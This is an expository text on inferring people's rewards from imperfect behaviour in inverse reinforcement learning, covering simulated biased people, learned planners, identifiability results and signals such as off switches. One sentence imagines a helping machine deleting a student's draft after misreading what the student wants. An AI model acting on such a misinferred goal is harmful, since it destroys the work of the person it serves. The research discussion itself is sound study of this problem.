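Imagine a flat with a hall and a kitchen. At each step a person can stay where they are or go to the other room, and this person always goes to the kitchen and stays there. Starting in the kitchen instead of the hall changes only the first reward they get, because they are in the kitchen from the next step on in any case. The condition therefore comes down to

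R(kitchen) ≥ R(hall)

Many pairs of numbers pass the test, including zero for both rooms. To choose among them, Ng and Russell looked for the reward that made the person's actions better than the next-best actions by as much as possible. They limited the size of any reward and penalized large ones. In the flat, a small penalty gives the kitchen the highest reward allowed and the hall the lowest, even if the person only slightly prefers the kitchen, while a large penalty gives both rooms zero.

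The condition does not allow for lapses. Suppose the person wanders from the kitchen back into the hall, and the observer takes this to be what they do in the kitchen. Each room must now be at least as good as the other, so only rewards that value the two rooms equally remain, and the observer loses the only thing they had learned.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this situation for any finite environment. They say that for some behaviour only the zero reward satisfies the condition, though strictly any reward that is the same everywhere does too. They also describe borderline cases, in which a useful reward fits but some other action always ties with the person's own. A small error in the observer's estimate of where the actions lead can then rule out every useful reward.

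Ng and Russell named people's suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later research, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018).

### Twelve simulated people on a grid

One response is to build people's biases into the model, but it is easy to pick the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who thinks the student overvalues immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. A machine designed to help, if it drew the same conclusion, might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

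Another response was to use deep learning to learn the bias from data. Shah and colleagues tested this on randomly generated 14-by-14 grids. Some squares were walls, and seven carried rewards or penalties. A simulated person could stay put or move in one of four directions, but a move sometimes sent them sideways instead.

They wrote six programs to act as people.

| Simulated person | How they plan |
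|---|---|
| Optimal | Solves Bellman's equation correctly |
| Naive discounter | Overvalues rewards that are close, doesn't foresee this, and stops at a small reward on the way to a large one |
| Sophisticated discounter | Feels the same temptation but foresees it, and takes a longer and riskier route to avoid it |
| Short-sighted | Plans only a few steps ahead and never considers distant rewards |
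| Overconfident | Underestimates the chance of slipping and walks close to penalties |
| Underconfident | Overestimates the chance of slipping and makes long detours |

Each also had a noisy copy, making twelve in total. The copy computed the value of each action in the same way but chose by the noisy-rational formula.

### A neural network in place of the person

A planner is the procedure, good or bad, that turns a person's reward into behaviour. Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner. It took in a map of the walls and rewards, ran ten rounds of a calculation modelled on Bellman's equation, and gave a probability for each action on each square. They could train it to behave like any of the twelve simulated people.

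They could also use the planner to infer rewards from observed behaviour. Keeping the planner fixed, they started with a guess at the rewards, compared the predicted behaviour with the observed behaviour, and adjusted the guess step by step to reduce the difference. This required the planner to be differentiable, meaning they could calculate how a small change in any reward would change the predicted actions.

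They compared four ways of getting the planner:

- To assume an optimal person, they trained the network on simulated optimal behaviour.
- To assume a noisy person, they trained it on simulated noisy-rational behaviour.
- To learn the planner with some known rewards, they trained it on 7,000 grids in which they gave it both the person's behaviour and the true rewards. They then inferred the rewards in 1,000 other grids.
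- To learn it without known rewards, they first trained the network to be optimal and made a first guess at the rewards. They then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour in 8,000 grids.

In every case, the observer had more complete data than anyone has about real people, because it saw what the person would do on every square, including how often a noisy person would take each action.

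The score is the share of the attainable reward that a perfect planner would get by acting on the inferred rewards. Potential shaping and rescaling the rewards don't affect the score because they don't change the best behaviour, so it counts only the mistakes that would matter when a machine acts for the person.

| Percentage of attainable reward | Assumed optimal | Assumed noisy | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known |
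|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal person | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Noisy copy of the optimal person | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Average of the six without noise | 86.6 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| Average of the six with noise | 47.4 | 84.8 | 92.5 | 85.8 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

(Adjusting the planner and the rewards by turns, instead of together, lowers the last figure to 85.0.)

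Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but it gained almost nothing over a fixed assumption that was right. The advantage of learning is that the observer doesn't need to know in advance which kind of person they are watching.

### Why a few slips do so much damage

Assuming too much rationality lowered the score far more than assuming too little. Treating the noisy version of the optimal person as optimal lowered it from 90.7% to 8.5%, while treating the optimal person as noisy lowered it from 87.3% to 73.9%.

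The fitting method explains much of this. When the person takes an action to which the planner gave probability p, the fit gets a penalty of −ln(p), which is close to zero when p is near 1 and very large when p is near 0.

Suppose a person at a junction turns towards a reward nine times in ten. Given the true reward, a planner trained on people who never slip might assign the correct turn a probability of 99.9%. If the penalty for each turn is its negative log-probability, the nine correct turns add almost nothing and the single slip adds 6.9. Given a false reward that makes both turns equally good, the planner assigns each a probability of 50%, and the penalties for the ten turns also add up to 6.9. After one slip in ten, the true reward fits no better than the claim that the person doesn't care which way they go. After two slips in ten, it fits worse, with a penalty of 13.8 against 6.9.

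A planner that expected one slip in ten would penalize the true reward by about 3.3 after one slip and 5.4 after two, and the true reward would still be favored in both cases.

An observer who assumes an optimal person can only explain slips by changing the inferred rewards, either by shrinking the differences between squares or by adding false rewards where the slips led. A noisy person can slip on any square of any grid, so the observer has many slips to explain.

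The damage from assuming an optimal person is hard to predict, though. The method that makes this assumption recovered only 7.0% of the reward when the person was noisy and overconfident, but 86.7% when the person was noisy and underconfident. Shah and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The opposite mistake, assuming that an optimal person is noisy, probably does harm by distorting the size of the inferred rewards. An observer with a fixed β who sees someone never slip must conclude that the best action is much better than the others on every square, even where the choice hardly matters. This exaggerates some differences more than others, but the good squares usually still look good.

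### Biases that hardly mattered

Assuming an optimal person still worked surprisingly well when the person's biases had a consistent direction. It recovered between 82.8% and 88.0% for the five biased people without noise, about the same as for the optimal person.

Shah and colleagues think this is because a person who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, however foolish the route. A machine that knows the best square can earn nearly all the available reward by going there and staying, so mistakes about the person's bias matter little in these grids. In a task where the route mattered as much as the destination, mistaking an overconfident person's risks for a taste for danger could lose much more reward.

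Biases mattered more when combined with noise. For the noisy versions of the two discounters, assuming plain noise recovered 77.3% and 74.5%, while learning the planner from known rewards recovered 98.5% and 98.8%, the best of the four methods. These last two scores are also higher than those for the same two discounters without noise, since the frequency of a person's mistakes shows how close the options were.

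An observer of real people can't calculate any of these scores, because the true reward is unknown. The usual substitute is to check how well a model predicts what people do next. Shah and colleagues made this check too, by moving the walls, keeping the rewards in place and predicting the person's actions on the new grids. For the noisy copy of the optimal person, assuming optimality predicted 56.7% of actions and assuming noise predicted 60.5%. Judging by those figures, one would think it hardly mattered which assumption the observer made, yet the first recovered 8.5% of the reward and the second 90.7%. (No method could score very high on prediction, because several actions are often equally good.)

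### Was learning worth the loss in accuracy?

Shah and colleagues were less enthusiastic about learning than their averages might suggest, because they concluded that the benefit of learning the planner was "dwarfed" by the loss from using a neural network to plan.

To measure the loss, they replaced the network with a planner that solves a smoothed version of Bellman's equation exactly. When the simulated person was optimal, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the attainable reward, compared with 86.9% and 88.5% for the two learning methods, so the neural network lost about ten percentage points. One reason may be that each round of the network's calculation passes values only between nearby squares, and ten rounds may not be enough to cross a 14 by 14 grid.

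But learning gained about as much as the ten points lost. On average, learning from known rewards scored ten points more than assuming noise and 22 more than assuming optimality.

The comparison also depends on testing the exact planner with a person who fits its assumption. The appendix lists its scores for all twelve people, which average 71.9%, well below both learning methods. The planner recovered only 8.7% with each of the noisy optimal and noisy overconfident people, and about 48% with each noisy discounter. The network trained to be optimal had similar scores. Planning more accurately doesn't help much when the observer's model treats slips as deliberate.

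Shah and colleagues' conclusion holds for the six people who never slip. The exact planner averaged 95.8% with them, about nine points more than either learning method, and it did better with each person, biased or not. Its lowest score was 87.5%, with the short-sighted person, perhaps because someone who never sees a distant reward doesn't lead the observer to it.

The experiment lacks an exact planner that allows for noise. It would probably do very well with the noisy copy of the optimal person, and might beat both learning methods. With the noisy discounters, it would have to gain more than 20 points on the network that assumed noise. Without that test, we can't tell whether an observer in 2019 should have preferred a learned planner or an exact noisy-rational one. But the exact optimal planner was a poor choice for anyone who might be watching someone who makes random errors.

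### The optimal planner as a starting point

The method that learned the planner without known rewards first trained the network to plan optimally. When Shah and colleagues left out this step, the average score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. In the version that alternated between adjusting the planner and the rewards, it fell from 85.0% to −3.9%, so a machine acting on the inferred rewards would have earned slightly less than zero.

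Unless the observer starts from an optimal planner, it can't rule out the absurd explanation from Armstrong and Mindermann's result, that the person tries as hard as possible to get what they want least. Starting there amounts to assuming that the person is at least trying to get what they want. Training then makes small adjustments, which are unlikely to turn a good planner into a perfectly bad one.

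If Shah and colleagues had stopped at the starting point, their method would have been the same as assuming an optimal person, which averaged 67.0%. Nearly all of the improvement to 86.4% came from the noisy people. For the noisy overconfident person, the score rose from 7.0% to 86.3%.

The perfectly rational chooser is useful as a first guess that the observer can revise. Used this way, it worked reasonably well with all twelve simulated navigators, whereas it failed badly with several of them as a fixed assumption. For four of the six navigators without noise, it even did better than learning from known rewards. Shah and colleagues think this is because the method that used known rewards had to learn to plan from scratch.

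Both methods assume that the person plans the same way in every grid. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably use different shortcuts for different tasks. The need for known rewards is also demanding, because a researcher can write 7,000 reward functions for simulated people but can't look up what a real person wanted on 7,000 occasions.

### Learning the reward without a planner

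Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, used the same grids without the planner. They trained a network to infer rewards directly from a person's behaviour, using 5,000 examples with known rewards. Shah and colleagues had learned from their examples how rewards lead to behaviour, and then had to work backwards to infer the rewards.

For every kind of simulated person, the direct method recovered nearly all the attainable reward and matched or beat learning a planner from known rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that learning a planner had been the bottleneck. The comparison can't prove this because they changed the whole method at once, but it does show that learning from data need not lead to the losses seen in 2019. An observer with enough examples could infer preferences without assuming anything about how rational the person is.

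They also tried the method on a simulated robot arm that behaved more strangely. In one test, the arm only gestured towards where an object should go and never picked it up. A program trained on the reward the method inferred brought the object 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a program trained on the true reward. Programs that imitated the gestures, or that inferred a reward by assuming near-optimal behaviour, made no progress.

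In another test, the arm always reached for the wrong place according to a fixed rule. The method still worked well, because someone who knows the rule can correct the error. Random errors were harder to correct than even very large consistent ones. On the grids, where consistent biases did little harm, an observer who assumed an optimal person would have found the opposite.

The method needs even more information about rewards than Shah and colleagues' did. For most of the robot tests, Schwarzer and colleagues provided 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and the true reward in 10,000 situations. In a simple reaching task with misleading demonstrations, the arm got 93% of the way to the goal with this much data, but only halfway with 80 tasks and 100 situations each. Where the data left gaps, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that a program could exploit.

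The new person must also behave like the people in the examples. If researchers know the rewards in the examples because they assigned the tasks, they must assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing their own goals. Since the method doesn't learn a planner, we can't use it to learn what mistakes the person makes, which someone advising them would need to know.

### Drivers who plan well for the wrong road

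Other researchers have kept the planner but specified most of it in advance. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates a driver who plans perfectly for a simplified picture of the road, which contains only the objects the driver pays attention to. A driver who pays no attention to a patch of ice takes the best route for a road without ice, and may skid into a parked car.

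A picture's value is how well the driver would actually do by relying on it, minus one for each object in it. The driver usually picks a picture with a high value, but habits also influence the choice. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to overlook ice, which the model represents with a number that makes pictures with ice in them less likely. The observer has to infer such numbers from the driver's routes.

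Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers on small grids with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The method recovered the drivers' habits about ice and cones quite well, but their habits about parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers nearly always attend to parked cars whatever their habits, so those habits rarely affect the route.

They then asked whether an observer could do without the idea of attention and treat the driver as a nearly rational person with unusual tastes. They simulated 100 trips by a driver who tended to overlook ice. They gave the observer the true rewards for reaching the goal and hitting things, and let the observer add an invented liking for ice. The observer could also adjust the discount factor, the rate of purely random actions, and β.

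Even with all this freedom, the model fitted poorly. The real driver crossed two patches of ice between the cones about equally often. The best-fitting imitation mostly crossed only the first, wandered more, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Giving the model a liking for ice does not reproduce the behavior of a driver who doesn't notice it, because a driver who likes ice still takes the danger of skidding into account.

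Banerjee and colleagues chose this single scenario to show that the failure can happen, and they don't claim that it always does. They also estimated simulated drivers' habits in ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, using about 12 minutes of driving for each driver. In both settings they assumed that the observer knows the rewards, and they left inferring rewards and attention together for future work. So they solved half of the problem that Shah and colleagues had posed, and they knew their planner had the right form because they had written the simulated drivers themselves.

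*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers what a demonstrator intends as a short program with subgoals and constraints. It assumes that the demonstrator plans like a robot planner with limited rationality, and the planner's form is again fixed in advance.

Two 2026 papers give the observer other kinds of help. *From Observation to Intervention* shows that an observer who controls the rewards can identify a user's confirmation bias by temporarily setting the rewards to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* assumes a known limit on how far each person falls short of optimal. In language-model training, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes several methods that adjust β rather than the planner, for example according to how long someone spends on a comparison.

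A fixed planner may be the wrong thing to look for. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier work on suboptimal people assumed their behaviour doesn't change over time, and drops that assumption. Shah and colleagues' simulated people were as short-sighted or overconfident in the last of their 8,000 grids as in the first, whereas a real person would probably have learned something by then.

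## Perfectly rational and biased simulated people compared for what their behaviour reveals

An observer who knows exactly how someone chooses can still learn nothing about what they want from watching them, if the person would have done the same thing whatever they wanted. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared nine kinds of simulated people, including a perfectly rational one, to see which reveal most about their rewards. The observer knew which kind they were watching. Almost every bias the researchers tried could make a person's rewards easier to infer than those of the rational person, whose rewards they had expected to be the easiest.

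They used simulated people so that they could choose each person's bias as well as the reward.

### Five places to change Bellman's equation

Chan and colleagues wrote each bias as a change to one part of Bellman's equation. If the reward can also depend on the state s′ that an action leads to, the equation is

V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) × { r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′) }

| Part changed | What the biased person does |
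|---|---|
| Maximum | Chooses by the noisy-rational formula |
| Transition probabilities | Misjudges how much they control events, or is too optimistic or pessimistic |
| Reward | Distorts gains and losses in the manner of prospect theory |
| Sum of present and future reward | Cares mostly about the best single moment |
| Discounting | Uses too low a γ, plans only a few steps ahead, or discounts the near future more steeply than the far future |

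For the noisy person, the maximum becomes an average of the actions' values that leans towards the better ones:

V(s) = Σ Q(s, a) × exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b))

So this person expects to make mistakes later and allows for them.

An optimist multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor that grows with its value, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(s′ | s, a) × exp(ω × { r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′) })

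At ω = 0 the person judges the odds correctly, and a negative ω makes them a pessimist. If two outcomes are equally likely and one is worth 1 unit more, the optimist with ω = 3.16 gives the better one a probability of 96%.

People sometimes judge an experience by its most intense moment and ignore how long it lasted. To represent this, the researchers replaced the sum in the curly brackets with

max { r(s, a, s′), (1 − α) × r(s, a, s′) + α × V(s′) }

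At α = 0, the person considers only the immediate reward. As α approaches 1, they aim for the highest single reward they can expect along the way.

### Twenty random problems

The main test used 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Every action led to one of two states at random. Three states each carried a reward with four possible values, giving 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible reward functions.

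The observer watched 3, 15 or 30 actions, then used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each reward function. This meant multiplying the function's earlier probability by the chance that this kind of person, with that reward, would have acted as the person did, then rescaling so that the probabilities summed to 1. The calculation was exact, so only uninformative behaviour could cause a poor result. The score was the log loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the observer finally gave the true reward, so an observer who is certain and right scores 0.

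Given enough data, every bias except the prospect-theory one made the simulated person reveal more than the perfectly rational person at one or more strengths of the bias. The advantage grew as the observer saw more actions. With 30 actions, the optimist with ω = 3.16 revealed the most, followed by a person who misjudged their control over events and a noisy person with β = 10.

Chan and colleagues call the second of these biases the illusion of control, but the best setting was closer to the opposite. The simulated person raises each probability to the power n, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. A large n makes them treat likely outcomes as certain, which is the illusion. The best value was n = 0.1, which makes them treat a 90% chance as about 55% and think luck decides nearly everything.

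Many other settings made the reward harder to infer, especially extreme ones. Picking each bias's best setting after seeing the results also favours the biased people, since the perfectly rational person has no setting to adjust. The experiment therefore shows that a bias can help a well-informed observer, but it gives no reason to think real people's biases have the most helpful strength.

The pattern was similar on a small icy grid with a hole and two rewards, where the behaviour is easier to follow. In one layout, a perfectly rational person takes a detour around the hole to reach a reward of 4, whether the other reward is worth 0 or 1. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1, so their route shows its value. In another layout, a rational person next to the hole backs away from it whichever reward is larger, while an optimist risks falling in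 and heads for the larger one.

### Better by one, two or three units

The effect is easiest to see in a single choice. Suppose an observer knows that someone prefers option A to option B by 1, 2 or 3 units, and wants to find out how many.

| A is better by | Perfectly rational person takes A | Noisy person with β = 1 takes A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 100% | 73% |
| 2 units | 100% | 88% |
| 3 units | 100% | 95% |

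An observer can't learn the size of the gap from the rational person's choices. As in the tea and coffee example, the noisy person's mistakes become rarer as the gap grows, so an observer who knows β can work out the gap from how often the noisy person takes B. This is harder when there is little noise, because at β = 10 the noisy person takes A more than 99.99% of the time whatever the gap.

Chan and colleagues measured how much behaviour reveals by its mutual information with the reward, which is the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty:

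I(reward; behaviour) = H(reward) − H(reward | behaviour)

H is the entropy, −Σ p × ln(p), which equals ln(N) when there are N equally likely possibilities. In the example, the observer starts with an uncertainty of ln(3), or about 1.10. The rational person's behaviour removes none of it, and the noisy person's behaviour removes all of it.

They proved two propositions about this quantity. The first is that, for any number of states, there are problems in which a perfectly rational person reveals nothing about the reward and some other person, who never acts randomly, reveals everything about it. In the proof, one action is always best, so the rational person always takes it. The other person follows a different pattern of actions for each reward. Two states with two actions each allow four patterns, enough for four rewards. Nobody behaves like this, and the researchers call the example contrived.

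The second proposition says the same about an ordinary noisy-rational person, and its proof is the example above with any number of possible gaps.

Both propositions assume that the observer sees the person's whole policy, meaning the exact probability of every action in every state, but real observers see only actions. One choice by the noisy person removes about 0.03 of the 1.10, and it would take roughly 150 choices to tell 88% from 95% with a 5% risk of error either way. The observer also has to know that the noise follows this formula. *Time will tell* (2018) notes that using noisy choices to predict new ones requires strong assumptions about how the noise is distributed.

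Noise also makes it harder to learn which option the person prefers. One choice by a rational person shows whether they prefer A or B, but a noisy person with β = 1 and a gap of 1 takes the worse option 27% of the time.

If A and B are always on offer, a machine choosing for this person doesn't need to know the gap, because it can just pick A. Chan and colleagues show that the gap can matter once the environment changes. Suppose A is now available only through a gamble that gives a 40% chance of A and otherwise leaves the person 1 unit worse off than B would. Compared with B, the gamble is worth

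0.4 × gap − 0.6

This is −0.2 if the gap is 1 and 0.2 if it is 2, so a machine that has learned only that A is better can't determine whether to accept.

But a perfectly rational person would refuse the same gamble if the gap were 1 and accept it if the gap were 2 or 3. A second gamble, with a two-in-seven chance of A, distinguishes 2 from 3 in the same way. These two gambles are therefore enough to identify a rational person's gap, while identifying the noisy person's takes about 150 repetitions of the original choice. The rational person revealed nothing at first because the observer offered a choice with an obvious answer.

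*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw, 2021) proves a more general result of this kind for yes-or-no decisions, showing that preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. A doctor with clear test results will treat the sick and send the healthy home, however they weigh treating a healthy patient against missing a sick one. Their decisions in borderline cases reveal how they weigh these two mistakes.

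Observing a second person can also help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) adds less skilled people to a perfectly rational one and assumes that the observer knows a limit on how much each loses through mistakes. If the expert takes A, and the observer knows that a novice who takes B loses at most 1.5 units, the gap must be 1. The novice helps only if they choose differently from the expert and the limit is fairly tight.

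### Drivers who overtake off the road

Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver who wants to keep up speed while moving into the right-hand lane, which has two slower cars in it. The four possible rewards differed in how much the driver cared about speed. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, took the first step, then planned again. The observer knew how far ahead the driver planned.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss |
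|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

An observer who gives each of the four rewards a probability of 25% without watching the driving scores ln(4), or 1.386. The driver who planned seven steps ahead therefore revealed almost nothing about their reward. This driver merged between the two cars however much they cared about speed. The more short-sighted drivers did the same, except that those who cared a lot about speed overtook by going off the road.

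The scores almost exactly match what this behaviour would produce. If two of the four rewards lead to overtaking, the observer is always left with two candidates and a loss of ln(2), or 0.693. If only one does, the observer identifies it when it is the true reward and is otherwise left with three candidates, for an average loss of ¾ × ln(3), or 0.824.

Even the driver who planned furthest ahead wasn't perfectly rational. The simulation moved in steps of a tenth of a second, so a seven-step plan covered only 0.7 seconds of driving. The researchers couldn't compute perfect driving, so they compared more and less short-sighted drivers.

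A second method, which estimated a single best-fitting reward, gave similar results. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true rewards, which is 1 when they differ only in scale, was 0.999, 0.940 and 0.350 for the three drivers. But the researchers started the search at the true reward to keep it from getting stuck, and this made the right answer easier to find.

They also checked how well a car would drive using the estimated rewards, on a scale where the best route scores 1 and driving straight ahead at constant speed scores 0. The scores were 0.939, 0.981 and 0.856. The estimate from the most far-sighted driver matched the true reward poorly but still produced fairly good driving. Similarly, Shah and colleagues' observers could often find the best square without understanding the person's bias.

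### Mistaking a bias for noise

So far the observer has known exactly how the person chooses. Chan and colleagues then had the observer assume the person was noisy-rational with β = 10 when the person had some other bias. This mistake hurt the observer's inferences far more than any of the biases did when the observer knew about them. In some cases, the observer would have done better to make no inference.

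Inferring a reward from behaviour can give a worse score than ignoring the behaviour, because log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. An observer who watches the driver, becomes almost certain of the wrong reward and gives the true one a probability of 1% has a log loss of 4.6, compared with 1.39 for an observer who doesn't watch.

On the icy grid, for example, someone who plans at most four steps ahead may head for the nearer of two rewards because they never consider the farther one. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearer reward can't be much worse.

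Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, had already found something similar with simulated people who were still learning a task. Suppose someone chooses between two buttons that each give an apple or a banana at random. An experienced person gains nothing by preferring either button, so their choices reveal nothing about their taste in fruit. A beginner who gets an apple first will tend to press the same button again if they like apples and switch if they don't.

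On a 5-by-5 grid with 25 possible rewards, learners revealed more about their rewards than experienced people did when both had β = 2, but less when both had β = 10. When the observer mistook a learner for an experienced person, or the reverse, the probability it gave the true reward barely rose above the initial 4%. The worst inferences came from the earliest attempts, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording them.

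The observer can avoid this without getting everything right. Chan and colleagues found that in many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength gave much better results than assuming noise. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, planning a fixed number of steps ahead and using too low a γ, was better than assuming noise.

An observer who knows the type of bias may also be able to estimate its strength. In a later simulation by Banerjee and colleagues, a driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice drove over the first of two icy patches and avoided the second, while a driver with a strong tendency drove over both. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an observer still needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

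Later mathematical work is less encouraging about small errors. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that even a slightly wrong discount factor can make the inferred reward far from the true one, although a wrong β does not have this effect.

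In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a person who differs very slightly from the observer's model but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. The construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happens to see, so it is unlikely to describe anyone real. They also prove that if behaviour responds smoothly to the reward, in a sense they define, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

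These results are consistent because they assume the observer has different amounts of prior knowledge. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify one reward, and Chan and colleagues gave their observer at most 64 possible rewards. The proofs about discount factors allow any reward, including odd ones that happen to fit the behaviour.

### Two people at the gym

With so many rewards to choose from, even an observer who knows the bias exactly can fail to learn what would be best for the person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of someone who might join a gym. Joining costs this person 1 unit, exercising costs 16, and the benefit afterwards is worth 30. They discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Before joining, they value the whole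 plan at

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so they join. Once inside, they value the rest of the plan at

−16 + 30/2 = −1

so they go home without exercising.

A second person with the same discounting might get 1 unit of pleasure from joining, lose 1 by exercising, and gain nothing afterwards. Joining is also worth 1 to this person, and exercising −1. If neither person foresees their change of mind, they behave identically. Adding noise doesn't help distinguish them, because people with the same β and the same differences in value between options make mistakes at the same rate.

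With a γ of 0.9, exercising is worth −16 + 27 = 11 to the first person and −1 to the second, so a patient friend should tell the first to exercise and the second not to. But the observer can't tell which of them needs the encouragement.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment where episodes end after a limited number of steps. Whatever the person's true reward, some other reward would lead them to behave the same way but would make different behaviour best for a steady discounter, unless the person and the steady discounter discount the first step equally. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the ambiguities that remain for a noisy-rational person with a steady, known γ, but those don't change what is best for that person in the same environment. So when the observer has no short list of plausible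 rewards, a person with a known bias can leave hidden something that a noisy-rational person would reveal.

### Teaching and timing real people

Chan and colleagues suggested training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that their behaviour reveals more about their preferences, and called for studies with real people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes randomised experiments that train people to compare two paths either by the rewards collected along them or by how far each falls short of the best possible decisions. This training aims to make people fit the observer's model, and the experiments don't test whether acting short-sightedly would make people more informative.

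Hong and colleagues used real people to test how much the observer's model of a person matters. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the observer had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and used it as the simulated player. They then gave the observer different models of this player, ranging from a near-optimal pilot to the imitation program itself.

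The inferred location became more accurate as the model came closer to the program, and there was no sign that a small error in the model ruined the result. Some improvement was inevitable because the last model was the program that produced the behaviour. The test also merged ten people into one and didn't compare them with perfectly rational players, so it can't show whether their mistakes made the pad easier to find.

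People also reveal how strongly they prefer something by how quickly they choose. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a standard psychological model in which evidence for each option builds up, with random fluctuations, until the person has enough to decide. The model predicts the same choice percentages as the noisy-rational formula, and also that people decide faster when the gap in value between the options is larger. If β is 1, the person takes A practically every time whether it is better by 10 units or 20, but they decide about twice as fast when the gap is 20. The observer can therefore use decision times to tell the two gaps apart without waiting for the person to make a mistake.

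The researchers fitted this model to three data sets of real people's choices and response times, then simulated further choices by those people. An observer who used both choices and response times identified each person's favourite option better than one who used choices alone. However, the method depends on people paying attention, which is hard to ensure when they answer questions online.

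## Comparisons, demonstrations and stop signals: how rational to assume the person is

People show a robot what they want in many ways besides demonstrating a task. They compare two of its attempts, push its arm aside, criticise it or switch it off. Jeon and colleagues proposed treating all of these as choices, so that an observer can apply the noisy-rational formula to each. The observer must also decide how rational to assume the person is, which may differ between someone pressing a button and someone steering a robot.

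### Switching off a robot as a choice

To treat a signal as a choice, the observer needs to know what else the person could have done. The observer also needs a rule that maps each option to robot behaviour, because the reward depends on what the robot does, not on which button someone presses. Jeon and colleagues call this rule the grounding.

| Signal | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
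|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths on offer | The path itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have taken | The path itself |
| Push on the robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Off switch | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on as planned |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | A random path among those that obey it |
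| Praise or criticism | Praising or criticising | The robot's path, or the path the person expected |

Suppose a robot is about to drive across a rug. Carrying on is worth −2 to its owner and stopping is worth 0. A perfectly rational owner always switches it off, and a noisy owner with β = 1 does so 88% of the time. If the owner does nothing, an observer who assumes perfect rationality concludes that carrying on is at least as good as stopping, while one who allows for noise treats the inaction as weaker evidence of this. Both conclusions assume that the owner was watching, since an owner in another room didn't choose to let the robot carry on.

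Considering what else the person could have said also helps the observer interpret instructions. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted that would probably have told it to stand still. If a person gives several signals, the observer can multiply the probabilities of the signals, using a separate β for each kind. Jeon and colleagues add that the kind of signal a person chooses is also informative, since someone who switches a robot off could have nudged it instead.

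### The choices of someone who accepts a fixed shortfall

Jeon and colleagues also derived the noisy-rational formula in a way that doesn't need the unseen reasons in Rust's bus study. They start with a person who doesn't insist on the best option, and whose choices are worse than the best by an amount ε on average:

Σ p(c) × r(c) = r(best) − ε

Here p(c) is the probability of choosing option c and r(c) is its reward. Many sets of probabilities satisfy this equation. The principle of maximum entropy is to pick the most spread-out set, meaning the one with the highest −Σ p × ln(p), because any other would assume a pattern in the person's choices that we have no evidence for.

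To find it, we maximise the entropy subject to the equation above and to the probabilities adding up to 1. With a multiplier for each condition, β and μ, the quantity to maximise is

−Σ p(c) × ln p(c) + β × (Σ p(c) × r(c) − r(best) + ε) − μ × (Σ p(c) − 1)

Setting its derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero gives

−ln p(c) − 1 + β × r(c) − μ = 0

so p(c) is proportional to exp(β × r(c)). Dividing by the sum over all options gives the noisy-rational formula. β is whatever number makes the average shortfall equal ε.

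With two options that differ by 1 unit, the shortfall is just the share of times the person takes the worse one.

| Average shortfall ε | β |
|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite |
| 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.27 | 1 |
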